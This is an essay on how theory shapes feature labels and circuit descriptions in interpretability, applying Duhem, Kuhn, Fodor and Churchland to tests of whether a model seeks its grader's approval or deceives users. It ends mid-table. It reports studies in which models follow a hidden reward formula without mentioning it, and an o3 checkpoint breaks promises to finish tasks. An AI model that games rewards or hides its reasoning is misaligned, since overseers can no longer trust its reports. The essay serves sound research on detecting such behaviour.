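# How theory shapes feature labels and circuit descriptions in neural network interpretability

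## From a network's numbers to a claim about its goals

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Engineers write the procedure by which a network learns, but not what it learns, and training produces a very large collection of numbers with no explanation of what they mean. Interpretability researchers find patterns in these numbers, name the patterns (for example, "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception"), and draw diagrams of how one leads to another. Some also use these descriptions as evidence about the network's goals.

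Interest in networks' goals comes largely from AI safety. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that good results on a finite set of tests do not establish which mechanism produced them. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, and examining their internals might reveal the difference. Whether it does depends on how the researcher turns a network's numbers into a description, because a description that already assumes a goal is a poor test of whether the network has that goal. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its content or meaning depends on theoretical assumptions, and such assumptions can enter a description of a network at several points.

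### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model works on text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, or vector. An activation is that vector at one layer and one position in the input. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, the layers pass information along a running total known as the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

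$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, so the activation at a late layer is a sum of contributions from all the layers before it.

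The obvious place to look for meaning is a neuron, a single entry of such a vector inside the MLP. Early researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars.

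This could have several causes. The network may store a concept along a direction that runs across many neurons, much as a diagonal line on a map runs both north and east. Noise during training may also spread one concept over several neurons. The explanation that has most influenced current methods is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses these can represent many more concepts, with some interference between them. The interference is low if few of the concepts occur at once.

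Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model that shows the effect. Its input $x$ has one entry per concept. The model compresses the input to a shorter vector, $h = Wx$, and rebuilds it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error $\sum_i a_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $a_i$ is the importance of concept $i$. With five concepts and a two-dimensional $h$, the model represents more of the concepts as each becomes rarer in the data.

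Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every concept, and note that methods based on superposition can find interpretable features even when there is no superposition. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis.

Researchers who look for directions also assume the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, an activation is approximately a weighted sum, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where each $\phi_i$ is the fixed direction of one concept and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. Adding more of a direction should then shift the model's behaviour towards the concept. Adding directions has this effect for many concepts but not for others, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation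 that holds in some settings.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active directions out of a large learned set. The set is the SAE's dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic. Let $x$ be an activation with $D$ entries, after rescaling, and let $F$ be the dictionary size. The encoder computes a strength for each direction:

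$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right).$$

It compares the activation with a learned pattern $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$, adds a learned offset, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i.$$

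Training adjusts all the learned quantities to reduce the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|_2.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term penalizes active directions, which keeps most strengths at zero. It multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder vector because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$, leaving the rebuilt activation unchanged. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

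Neither term in the training loss measures meaning. Researchers hope that a description with few active parts will also be one people can understand. Templeton and colleagues say they have no gold standard for judging a dictionary's quality, so they use the training loss as a proxy.

The researcher makes many choices before training begins. Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so needs less compute, and they chose the point halfway through the model because they expected abstract features there. They trained only on text, set $\lambda$ to 5, and built dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. Other groups replace the sparsity penalty with a different rule, such as keeping only the $k$ largest strengths. The features found also depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random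 starting values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that many features recur in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the description of the network's activations at each token used, on average, fewer than 300 of the millions of available directions. The activations rebuilt from these descriptions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to about a third unexplained. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the directions were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

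### From directions to words

A feature is one direction in a dictionary, together with how strongly it is active on each input. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that corresponds to a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with that concept. A direction taken straight from an SAE may have neither property.

A label is a short description of a feature, written by a person or a language model. Templeton and colleagues looked at the 20 texts that most activated a feature and proposed a description. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the description fitted samples of text that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

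A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a named computation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. In their diagram of the computation, a feature labeled "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

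A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they choose. One method needs only pairs of prompts. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" from the activation at the end of a longer version that mentions grading. The difference is a direction, and researchers treat an activation that points the same way as a sign of the property.

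A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs jointly with a second model, which has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. The descriptions are easy to read but contain errors. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

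In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's activations to see how its output changes, usually by adding a multiple of some direction or removing that direction. If the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes a feature correctly, increasing that feature's activation should make the network produce text about the bridge.

### One claim, step by step

The claim "this model is trying to please its grader" is a goal hypothesis, meaning a claim about what a network is trying to bring about rather than how it behaves. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The natural alternative is that the model is trying to help the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain that the two hypotheses are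 hard to tell apart because a model with either goal would behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the user wanted.

Suppose a model writes a program, handles an edge case the user didn't mention, and adds a neat comment. The hidden tests check the edge case, and the grader likes comments, but the user may well like them too. A researcher wants to know whether the model was working for the grader or the user.

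A researcher must first choose which activations to study, because a model computes a vector at every layer for every token, far more than anyone will read. To study awareness of graders during the training of a model related to Mythos 5, Anthropic's researchers randomly sampled 50 tokens from the text the model wrote in each coding task. In an experiment on rewards, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the activations at a single punctuation mark, where the information about reward seemed strongest. Both procedures are reasonable, but the researchers chose them.

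Next she runs the activations through an SAE and finds an active feature. The features she can find depend on the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues report that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before they get their own feature. A small dictionary might have one direction for every kind of assessment, from school exams to restaurant reviews, while a larger one might have a direction for automated checks on code. Whether the model "has a grader feature" therefore depends partly on $F$.

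The next step is to label the feature. Suppose it is most active on marking schemes, failed software tests and a customer's list of requirements. "Grader" and "standards that a piece of work has to meet" both summarise these texts fairly, and both could earn a 3 on a scale that rates the fit of one description at a time, but they suggest different goals. The network and the SAE determine how the texts are ranked, while the researcher, or a language model she uses, chooses the label. Anthropic's study also sorted cases into "nominal" awareness, where the model merely registers that a grader exists, and "exploitative" awareness, where it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. A Claude model did the sorting, using the verbaliser's descriptions, the nearby text and a summary of the training environment.

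To build a circuit, the researcher must choose the behaviour to explain, the inputs to study it on, and the size of the parts, such as whole attention heads or single features. In one common approach, Barez and colleagues write, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of queries. If the user and the grader want the same thing in every query, the circuit will run from the feature to the extra code whichever label she has given the feature. The diagram for a model that aims to please the grader could then be identical, except for that label, to the diagram for one that aims to help the user.

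The last step is to say that the model is "trying" to do something. Discussing their own features for deception, Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying. Likewise, a model can represent a grader without trying to satisfy it. A model whose goal is to help a programmer has good reason to represent the tests, since the programmer wants them to pass. Anthropic similarly cautions that a description from its verbaliser shows, on its own, only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it.

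Changing a network's activations can provide some evidence about its goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt (the text that a developer places before the user's message) containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula and almost always an even one with it, and it never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbaliser's description of the model's activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This made odd answers much more frequent, and had a larger effect than adding a random direction. That is good evidence that information about reward, in the place where they looked, affects the answer. It is weaker evidence about a goal, because a model that follows the developer might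 treat the formula in the system prompt as an instruction. Such a model would also switch to odd numbers once the formula seemed to punish even ones. The researchers also describe the model's behaviour on this prompt as brittle.

Højmark and colleagues separate the hypotheses by setting the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. They first taught a model only one party's preferences, but the results were ambiguous because a model that learns what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer it too. They then trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the second, these preferences are swapped. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise in order to finish the task 87% of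 the time in the first condition and 9% in the second. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. A model that aimed only to satisfy its developers should have broken the promise more often in the second condition.

This is behavioural evidence, and fairly strong for the late checkpoint on that task, but it leaves questions that internal evidence could help answer. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts, which they admit to having picked for effect, in which models treat a choice between grader and user as a test and side with the user for that reason. Their measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. And most of a model's work involves no conflict between grader and user. An internal finding bears on these cases only if it would be likely in a model seeking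 the grader's approval and unlikely in one seeking the user's benefit. An active feature labelled "grader" does not meet that standard, since a helpful programming assistant would probably have one too. A state would come much closer if it followed the grader's preferences where they differ from the user's, and if altering it changed the output.

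## The philosophical dispute over theory-laden observation

Long before anyone trained a neural network, philosophers of science were asking whether evidence can presuppose the theory it supports. In the first half of the twentieth century, the logical empiricists hoped to base science on reports that anyone could check, whatever theory they held. *Theory and Observation in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives one of their examples, a report that an instrument's pointer coincides with a numbered mark on a dial. Scientists who hold different theories could still agree on where the pointer is. Philosophers who call observation theory-laden doubt that even these reports are free of theory.

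### Duhem, Hanson and Kuhn

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that observing with instruments depends on theory. In his example, a visitor to a laboratory sees a physicist putting metal pegs into holes while a mirror on an iron bar throws a moving band of light onto a scale. If the visitor asks what he is doing, the physicist will say that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not that he is studying the swings of an iron bar. The visitor needs electrical theory to understand the answer, and the physicist needs it to infer the resistance from the band of light.

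Norwood Russell Hanson extended the claim from instruments to eyesight in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined Tycho Brahe, who believes that the Sun circles a fixed Earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believes that the Earth moves, watching the dawn together. The same light reaches their eyes, but according to Hanson, Tycho sees the Sun climb above the horizon while Kepler sees the horizon roll away beneath a stationary Sun. Hanson dismissed as "too easy" the reply that both men make the same observation and interpret it differently, though he did not mean that observers invent facts. In *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025) interpret the example to mean that the astronomers receive the same stimuli but organise them under different theoretical commitments.

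Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) applied the idea to whole scientific communities. Scientists in a field share a paradigm, which is a body of theory, technique and standard examples that they absorb in training. Kuhn held that when the paradigm changes, they see the world of their research differently. In support, he cited a psychology experiment in which people glimpsed playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a red six of spades, and often reported seeing ordinary cards. Results like this made him suspect that "something like a paradigm is prerequisite to perception itself".

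These authors make at least three independent claims. The perceptual claim is that a person's theories change how things look to her. The semantic claim is that theories determine what observation words mean. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, so "I can see three planets" meant something different then. The measurement claim, from Duhem, is that a reading is evidence only given other claims about how the instrument works. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of a patient's temperature. If this kind of thermometer, used in this way, does not track body heat, the reading supports no conclusion about the patient's temperature, even if the nurse has never thought about how thermometers work.

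Software reads out a network's activations exactly, so the perceptual claim applies at a later step, when a researcher reads the texts that most activate a feature and sees a common theme. The semantic claim concerns words such as "grader" and "deception" in the label she writes. The measurement claim concerns the SAE that produced the feature.

### The exchange between Fodor and Churchland

Philosophers examined the perceptual claim most closely in the 1980s. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) accepted much of the psychology Kuhn had relied on. The pattern of light on the retina is compatible with many scenes, so the visual system must use background assumptions to settle on one. But Fodor argued that this doesn't mean a physicist's theories affect what she sees, because for that her visual system would need access to all of her beliefs, or at least an arbitrarily large part of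 them.

Fodor's evidence that perception lacks access to most of the perceiver's beliefs was the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards, and the line with the outward fins looks longer. In the textbook explanation, the visual system treats the figures as corners in three dimensions. The outward fins suggest a corner that recedes from the viewer, like the far corner of a room. If two lines take up the same space on the retina, the one farther away must be longer, so the viewer sees it as longer. This is a kind of inference from assumptions about space. Yet someone who has measured the lines and knows the explanation still sees them as unequal. Fodor concluded that perception draws inferences but is "encapsulated" from most of what the perceiver believes. Scientists with rival theories can therefore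 see the same thing, and can see when a prediction they favour fails.

Fodor limited this conclusion to how things look, as opposed to what people believe when they see them. People familiar with the illusion don't believe that one line is longer, even though it looks longer. He also limited it to the effect of a person's present beliefs. He allowed that long experience can change the assumptions that the visual system uses, and he reported that children, who have seen fewer corners, are less susceptible to the illusion.

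Fodor treated the other two claims more briefly. He granted that how scientists ordinarily talk about observation depends on theory. For example, a psychologist calls reaction times "observed" only as long as she trusts the clock. He answered the semantic claim by suggesting that a word such as "white" may get its meaning from its causal connection with white things, a connection that people with different theories can share. He was responding to Paul Churchland, who had argued in a 1979 book that observation words get their meaning from the network of beliefs around them.

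Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, answered that encapsulation would not make perception neutral even if it were real. He counted a judgement as neutral only if its truth does not depend on any general assumption about the world. If evolution has given everyone the same assumptions, people will agree but may all be wrong, a situation Churchland called "universal dogmatism".

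Churchland also thought encapsulation was almost certainly false. People who wear lenses that turn their vision upside down are badly disoriented at first, even though they know what the lenses do. They adjust after about a week of practice at ordinary activities, and are briefly disoriented again when they take the lenses off. Trained musicians hear chords and structure that untrained listeners miss. The textbook explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that it results from learning, so different training might remove it. Churchland added that nobody had ever claimed that adopting a new belief is enough to change perception. Kuhn, for example, had stressed a long apprenticeship.

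Churchland's last argument was independent of how flexible the senses are. He imagined a community that believes in caloric, the invisible fluid with which early scientists explained heat. When its members touch a hot kettle, they judge without conscious inference that its caloric pressure is high. If they put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water then feels different to each hand, even when they know why. A philosopher in this community could reason as Fodor did and conclude that judgements of caloric pressure are theory-neutral, although they presuppose a fluid that does not exist.

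Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, denied that he had promised any guarantee of truth. In his view, scientists need to be able to agree on what they see despite their disagreements. He conceded that the visual system's assumptions about how solid objects project onto the retina are a bias, but said that almost no scientific dispute depends on them. Scientists can even discover such a bias through observations it does not affect, much as anyone can measure the two Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler.

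Fodor then argued that Churchland's evidence did not support Kuhn. The lenses exploit an ability one would expect the brain to have, since it must recalibrate the relation between eye and hand as the body grows. Accordingly, people adapt well when they move about and handle things, and hardly at all when someone wheels them around. Churchland needed a case in which learning physics alters the visual field, and he had none. He also had not shown that musicians hear music differently rather than label it differently, or that the theory makes the difference rather than the hours of listening. The caloric story showed only that beliefs affect how people describe their experiences. Fodor called the question of what long training does in general "moot" and left it to future experiments.

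The Müller-Lyer illusion is good evidence that a belief need not change how things look, and Churchland's paper does not show that learning a scientific theory does. But Churchland was right that agreement among observers does not make their perception neutral. Fodor's reply defends only the weaker claim that perception, though it relies on assumptions, is neutral with respect to most disputes. The effect of upbringing and training remained open. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Muller-Lyer Illusion*, later brought in older cross-cultural studies in which some populations were much less susceptible to the illusion. If those findings are sound, they favour Churchland on this point, though they concern the surroundings in which people grow up rather than the theories they learn.

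Fodor and Churchland were also partly arguing about different things. Ishida and Tsugita, in *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, separate perceptual experience from perceptual judgement. Fodor's illusion is evidence about experience, while Churchland's caloric story is about judgement. A feature label is a judgement in words, so Churchland's story is the closer parallel. Two researchers may have the same experience of a list of texts and still write different labels.

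### Data and phenomena

James Bogen and James Woodward shifted attention away from perception altogether in *Saving the Phenomena* (1988). They distinguished data, the records that a particular apparatus produces on a particular occasion, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that scientists infer from data. To find the melting point of lead, for example, a chemist takes many thermometer readings, which vary with the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the chemist's care. A theory of metals has to explain the melting point, which does not depend on these factors, rather than the scatter in the readings.

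On this view, theory nearly always influences the data, so it matters more whether researchers with different instruments and background assumptions arrive at the same phenomenon. In interpretability, the data include activations, a feature's strength on a given text, and a list of the 20 most activating texts. "This model represents its grader" is a claim about a phenomenon. It would gain support if researchers also reached it using other dictionaries, other seeds and methods other than SAEs, provided these did not share a mistaken assumption.

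### When dependence on theory does harm

Philosophers of science have largely stopped looking for theory-free observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether theoretical assumptions do any harm if they are correct, since without them a number in a notebook would not count as a temperature. However, researchers often cannot be sure that their assumptions are correct. They can more easily check whether those assumptions are independent of the hypothesis they are testing.

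Anyone who uses a mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks assumes that mercury expands evenly as it warms. This does no harm when a doctor checks a patient for fever, because mercury expands in the same way whether or not the patient has one. But the same assumption undermines the test if a physicist uses the thermometer to find out whether mercury expands evenly. The height of the column will agree perfectly with the temperature shown however mercury behaves, because the marks define the temperature by the height. She needs another way to measure temperature, such as a gas thermometer.

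The likelihood ratio makes this exact. Let $H$ be the hypothesis and $E$ the result of the test. The ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)},$$

the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on $H$ after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A procedure that yields the same result whether or not the hypothesis holds has a ratio of 1. It leaves the odds where they were and tests nothing. That is the physicist's position with her single thermometer.

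In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is trying to please its grader. She then finds a feature that she labels "grader", and she would find one in 90% of models with that goal. If she would also find one in 90% of models without the goal, her estimate should stay at 20%. If she would find one in only 60% of models without it, the feature is 1.5 times as common in models with the goal, and her estimate should rise to about 27%. If she would find one in only 10%, the feature is nine times as common, and her estimate should rise to about 69%. The label is the same in all three cases, so a reader cannot judge the strength of the evidence from its wording alone.

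An assumption can also be independent of the hypothesis and still be uncertain. Let $a$ be the probability that the method works, and suppose that this is the same whether or not $H$ is true. When the method works, it gives result $E$ with probability $p$ if $H$ is true and $q$ if it is false. When it fails, it gives $E$ with probability $r$ in either case. Then

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{a\,p + (1-a)\,r}{a\,q + (1-a)\,r}.$$

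With $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, a method that certainly works has a ratio of 9. The ratio falls to about 4.6 if the method has only an 80% chance of working, and to 1 if it never works. An unreliable but independent method therefore gives weaker evidence, and a researcher who knows how unreliable it is can allow for that.

The problem is worse when belief in $H$ influences which results she accepts. Suppose she is convinced that the model wants to please its grader. She trains a dictionary, finds no feature for graders, decides that the dictionary was too small, and trains another. If some dictionary will eventually contain a plausible candidate whether or not she is right, her search always ends the same way and its ratio is 1. The search would be a test only if some outcome could have led her to give up the hypothesis. Each decision may still look sensible on its own, because a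 larger dictionary does sometimes reveal a rarer concept and, as Duhem pointed out, a prediction may fail because some other assumption is false. Judging a method by whether it gives the expected answer also leads to what sociologists of science call the experimenter's regress.

We therefore need to ask which theory a method depends on, as well as whether it is theory-laden. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, make a related criticism of philosophers who find theory in every part of machine learning. They restrict "theory" to the knowledge of the science where a machine-learning model is used, such as biology. They argue that engineers can build and train the model without that knowledge, although scientists need it to use the result. The same distinction is useful within interpretability. A researcher can train an SAE without any view about the model's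 goals, because the training loss rewards only accuracy and sparsity. Assumptions about goals are more likely to enter when she chooses which activations to study and when she writes the labels.

### Interpretability researchers on their own assumptions

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that the best explanation of a network depends on the interpreter. It is theory-laden because it depends on the concepts she already has and what she finds easy to understand, and value-laden because it depends on what she wants to do with it. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing safety requires a more precise one.

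Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main example is SAEs. Using an SAE means assuming that features are linear and sparse, even though nobody tells the method which concepts to find. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the largest strengths, also works well only if a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. They also cite a general result that no unsupervised method can separate the underlying factors in data without some prior assumption about their structure, so in their view researchers can only choose which assumptions to make.

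This does not make interpretability circular. The SAE's assumption that features are linear and sparse has no obvious connection to whether a model is trying to please its grader, so an error in that assumption would normally make a test for that goal less precise rather than determine its result in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that some explanations are better than others. They require explanations to be falsifiable, and they call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the model's at each layer. Researchers can use this standard to rule out a mistaken account of the computation, but not to choose between the labels "grader" and "standards that a piece of work has to meet" for the same direction, because the activations are identical under both.

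Their criteria for representation, which they adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, come closer to doing so. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. A researcher could apply these criteria to texts that set a standard but involve no grader. If the feature is just as active on these texts, and changing it has the same effect, the label "grader" is too narrow.

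Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues' *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls for closer philosophical scrutiny of the field's assumptions, including the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control. This is sensible advice, but it carries a risk when researchers want to detect a particular goal. A researcher who tries several divisions and keeps the one in which the goal is easiest to see lets her hypothesis influence the choice of parts. She can avoid this by choosing the division on other grounds, or by testing it on models whose goals she already knows.

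Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for the input property it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A direction in an SAE's dictionary is at most a vehicle, and a label is a hypothesis about its content. Even a correct label would leave open what attitude the model takes to that content. For example, believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. Williams and colleagues consider how models might realise this difference an important and under-investigated question.

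They do not measure how often unexamined assumptions have misled interpretability researchers, so their paper is better evidence that the questions are open than that existing results are wrong. But their discussion of deception shows how researchers can prejudge a result through their choice of a single word. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, and whether language models have intentions is controversial. Under this definition, a researcher who labels a feature "deception", and means that the model is deceiving someone, has already attributed an intention to the model, so she cannot cite the label as evidence that the intention exists. The label "active on texts in which one person misleads another" might fit the same activations equally well without implying that the model has intentions.

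## Auxiliary assumptions in tests of goal hypotheses

Suppose a researcher has labelled a feature "deception" and predicts that its activation will rise above some threshold when a model misleads a user. If the activation stays below the threshold, the model may have been honest. But the label may also have been wrong, in which case the low activation is not evidence of honesty.

Physicists have long faced the same difficulty. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book, argued that they can never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction they also need auxiliary assumptions, which are claims other than the hypothesis under test. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the auxiliaries and $O$ is the predicted observation, a failed prediction has the form

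$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow O, \qquad \text{not-}O, \qquad \text{therefore not-}(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n).$$

At least one member of the group is false, but the experiment does not show which.

One of Duhem's examples concerns the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Otto Wiener reasoned that if Franz Neumann's view of this direction was right, light and dark bands should appear in a certain set-up. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness recorded on a photographic plate measures the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's view is consistent with the result if brightness measures potential energy instead. The dispute was then about what the measurement meant, and a dispute about a model's honesty can similarly become one about what a label means.

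Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient without dissecting him, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Interpretability researchers resemble the watchmaker in that they can read and change every number in a network. But, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, features are entities that researchers have to posit, like subatomic particles in physics. A researcher therefore cannot inspect a claim such as "this direction represents deception" on its own, as she can a weight.

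### Neptune and Vulcan

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, describes two cases in which astronomers had to decide what was wrong when a prediction failed. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory and gave up an auxiliary assumption about the number of planets. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus and worked out where it had to be. In 1846, observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

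Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. Its closest point to the Sun was moving faster than the theory predicted, by about 41 arcseconds per century (little more than a hundredth of a degree) according to Simon Newcomb's 1898 figure. Leverrier again proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. In this case the theory was wrong. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he proposed in 1915 to replace Newton's, gives about 43 arcseconds, within Newcomb's margin of error.

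Psychologists often treat rescuing a belief with a new auxiliary assumption as a flaw in human reasoning, but Gershman (2019) notes that it can also lead to discoveries, as when Leverrier explained anomalies in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, later found and named Neptune. He explained anomalies in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, doesn't exist. A researcher reasons similarly if a "deception" feature doesn't activate and she suggests that the dictionary was too small to contain the right direction. We can't tell from this reasoning alone whether she is correct.

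### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Gillies considers the name "Duhem–Quine thesis" a misnomer, because Duhem and Quine claimed different things. Duhem was writing about physics, and thought that a physiologist who cuts a nerve and watches for paralysis has a simpler task than a physicist. Gillies thinks Duhem's claim is too broad even for physics. Enough observations of a planet's position could refute Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, with hardly any help from other hypotheses. Newton's laws of motion, however, yield no predictions about the planets without further assumptions, such as that gravity is the only force acting on them.

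Duhem also believed that scientists can settle a question that logic leaves open. Jean-Baptiste Biot had long defended the theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, Biot could have kept the theory by changing another assumption. He gave up the theory instead, and Duhem thought that defending it any longer would have shown a lack of "good sense".

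The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's problem beyond physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he went further than Duhem, arguing that our statements about the world are tested against experience together, that we can keep any statement by changing enough of the others, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision. Tests of goal hypotheses need only Duhem's version. Explaining a silent feature doesn't require revising logic, because several ordinary assumptions could easily be false.

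### Five auxiliaries between a goal and a feature

Suppose the hypothesis is that a coding model is secretly trying to mislead its users about the quality of its work. A researcher who tests this by watching a "deception" feature relies on at least five auxiliary assumptions:

- The dictionary contains the relevant direction. Even a dictionary large enough to cover deception may have split it into many narrower features.
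- The label is right. The feature might really respond to crime fiction, or to any mention of a secret.
- The network uses the feature. If nothing later in the computation depends on it, its activity is a poor guide to what the model is trying to do.
- The test inputs engage the goal. A model that conceals failed tests has nothing to conceal in a task where every test passes.
- The words "goal" and "deception" apply. A model may report success out of a habit that training has left it with, without aiming at anyone's false belief.

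If the feature doesn't activate, the researcher can keep the hypothesis and blame the dictionary, the label or the inputs. Even if it does activate, she can't conclude anything about a goal unless the label is right, the network uses the feature and the terms used to describe goals apply to the network. If each of these five assumptions independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

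### How doubt about a label weakens the evidence

The effect of doubt about a single auxiliary, the label, is easy to calculate. Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* models an instrument that is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, and assumes that its reliability is independent of the hypothesis under test. The following example uses the same structure with invented numbers.

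Before the test, the researcher assigns a probability of 0.2 to the model engaging in hidden deception and 0.5 to the label being reliable. If the label is reliable, the feature fires with probability 0.8 when the model is deceptive and 0.1 when it isn't. If the label is unreliable, the feature fires with probability 0.4 either way. The researcher then runs the test, and the feature fires.

| Model deceptive? | Label reliable? | Probability before | Chance of firing | Product | Probability after firing |
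|---|---|---|---|---|---|
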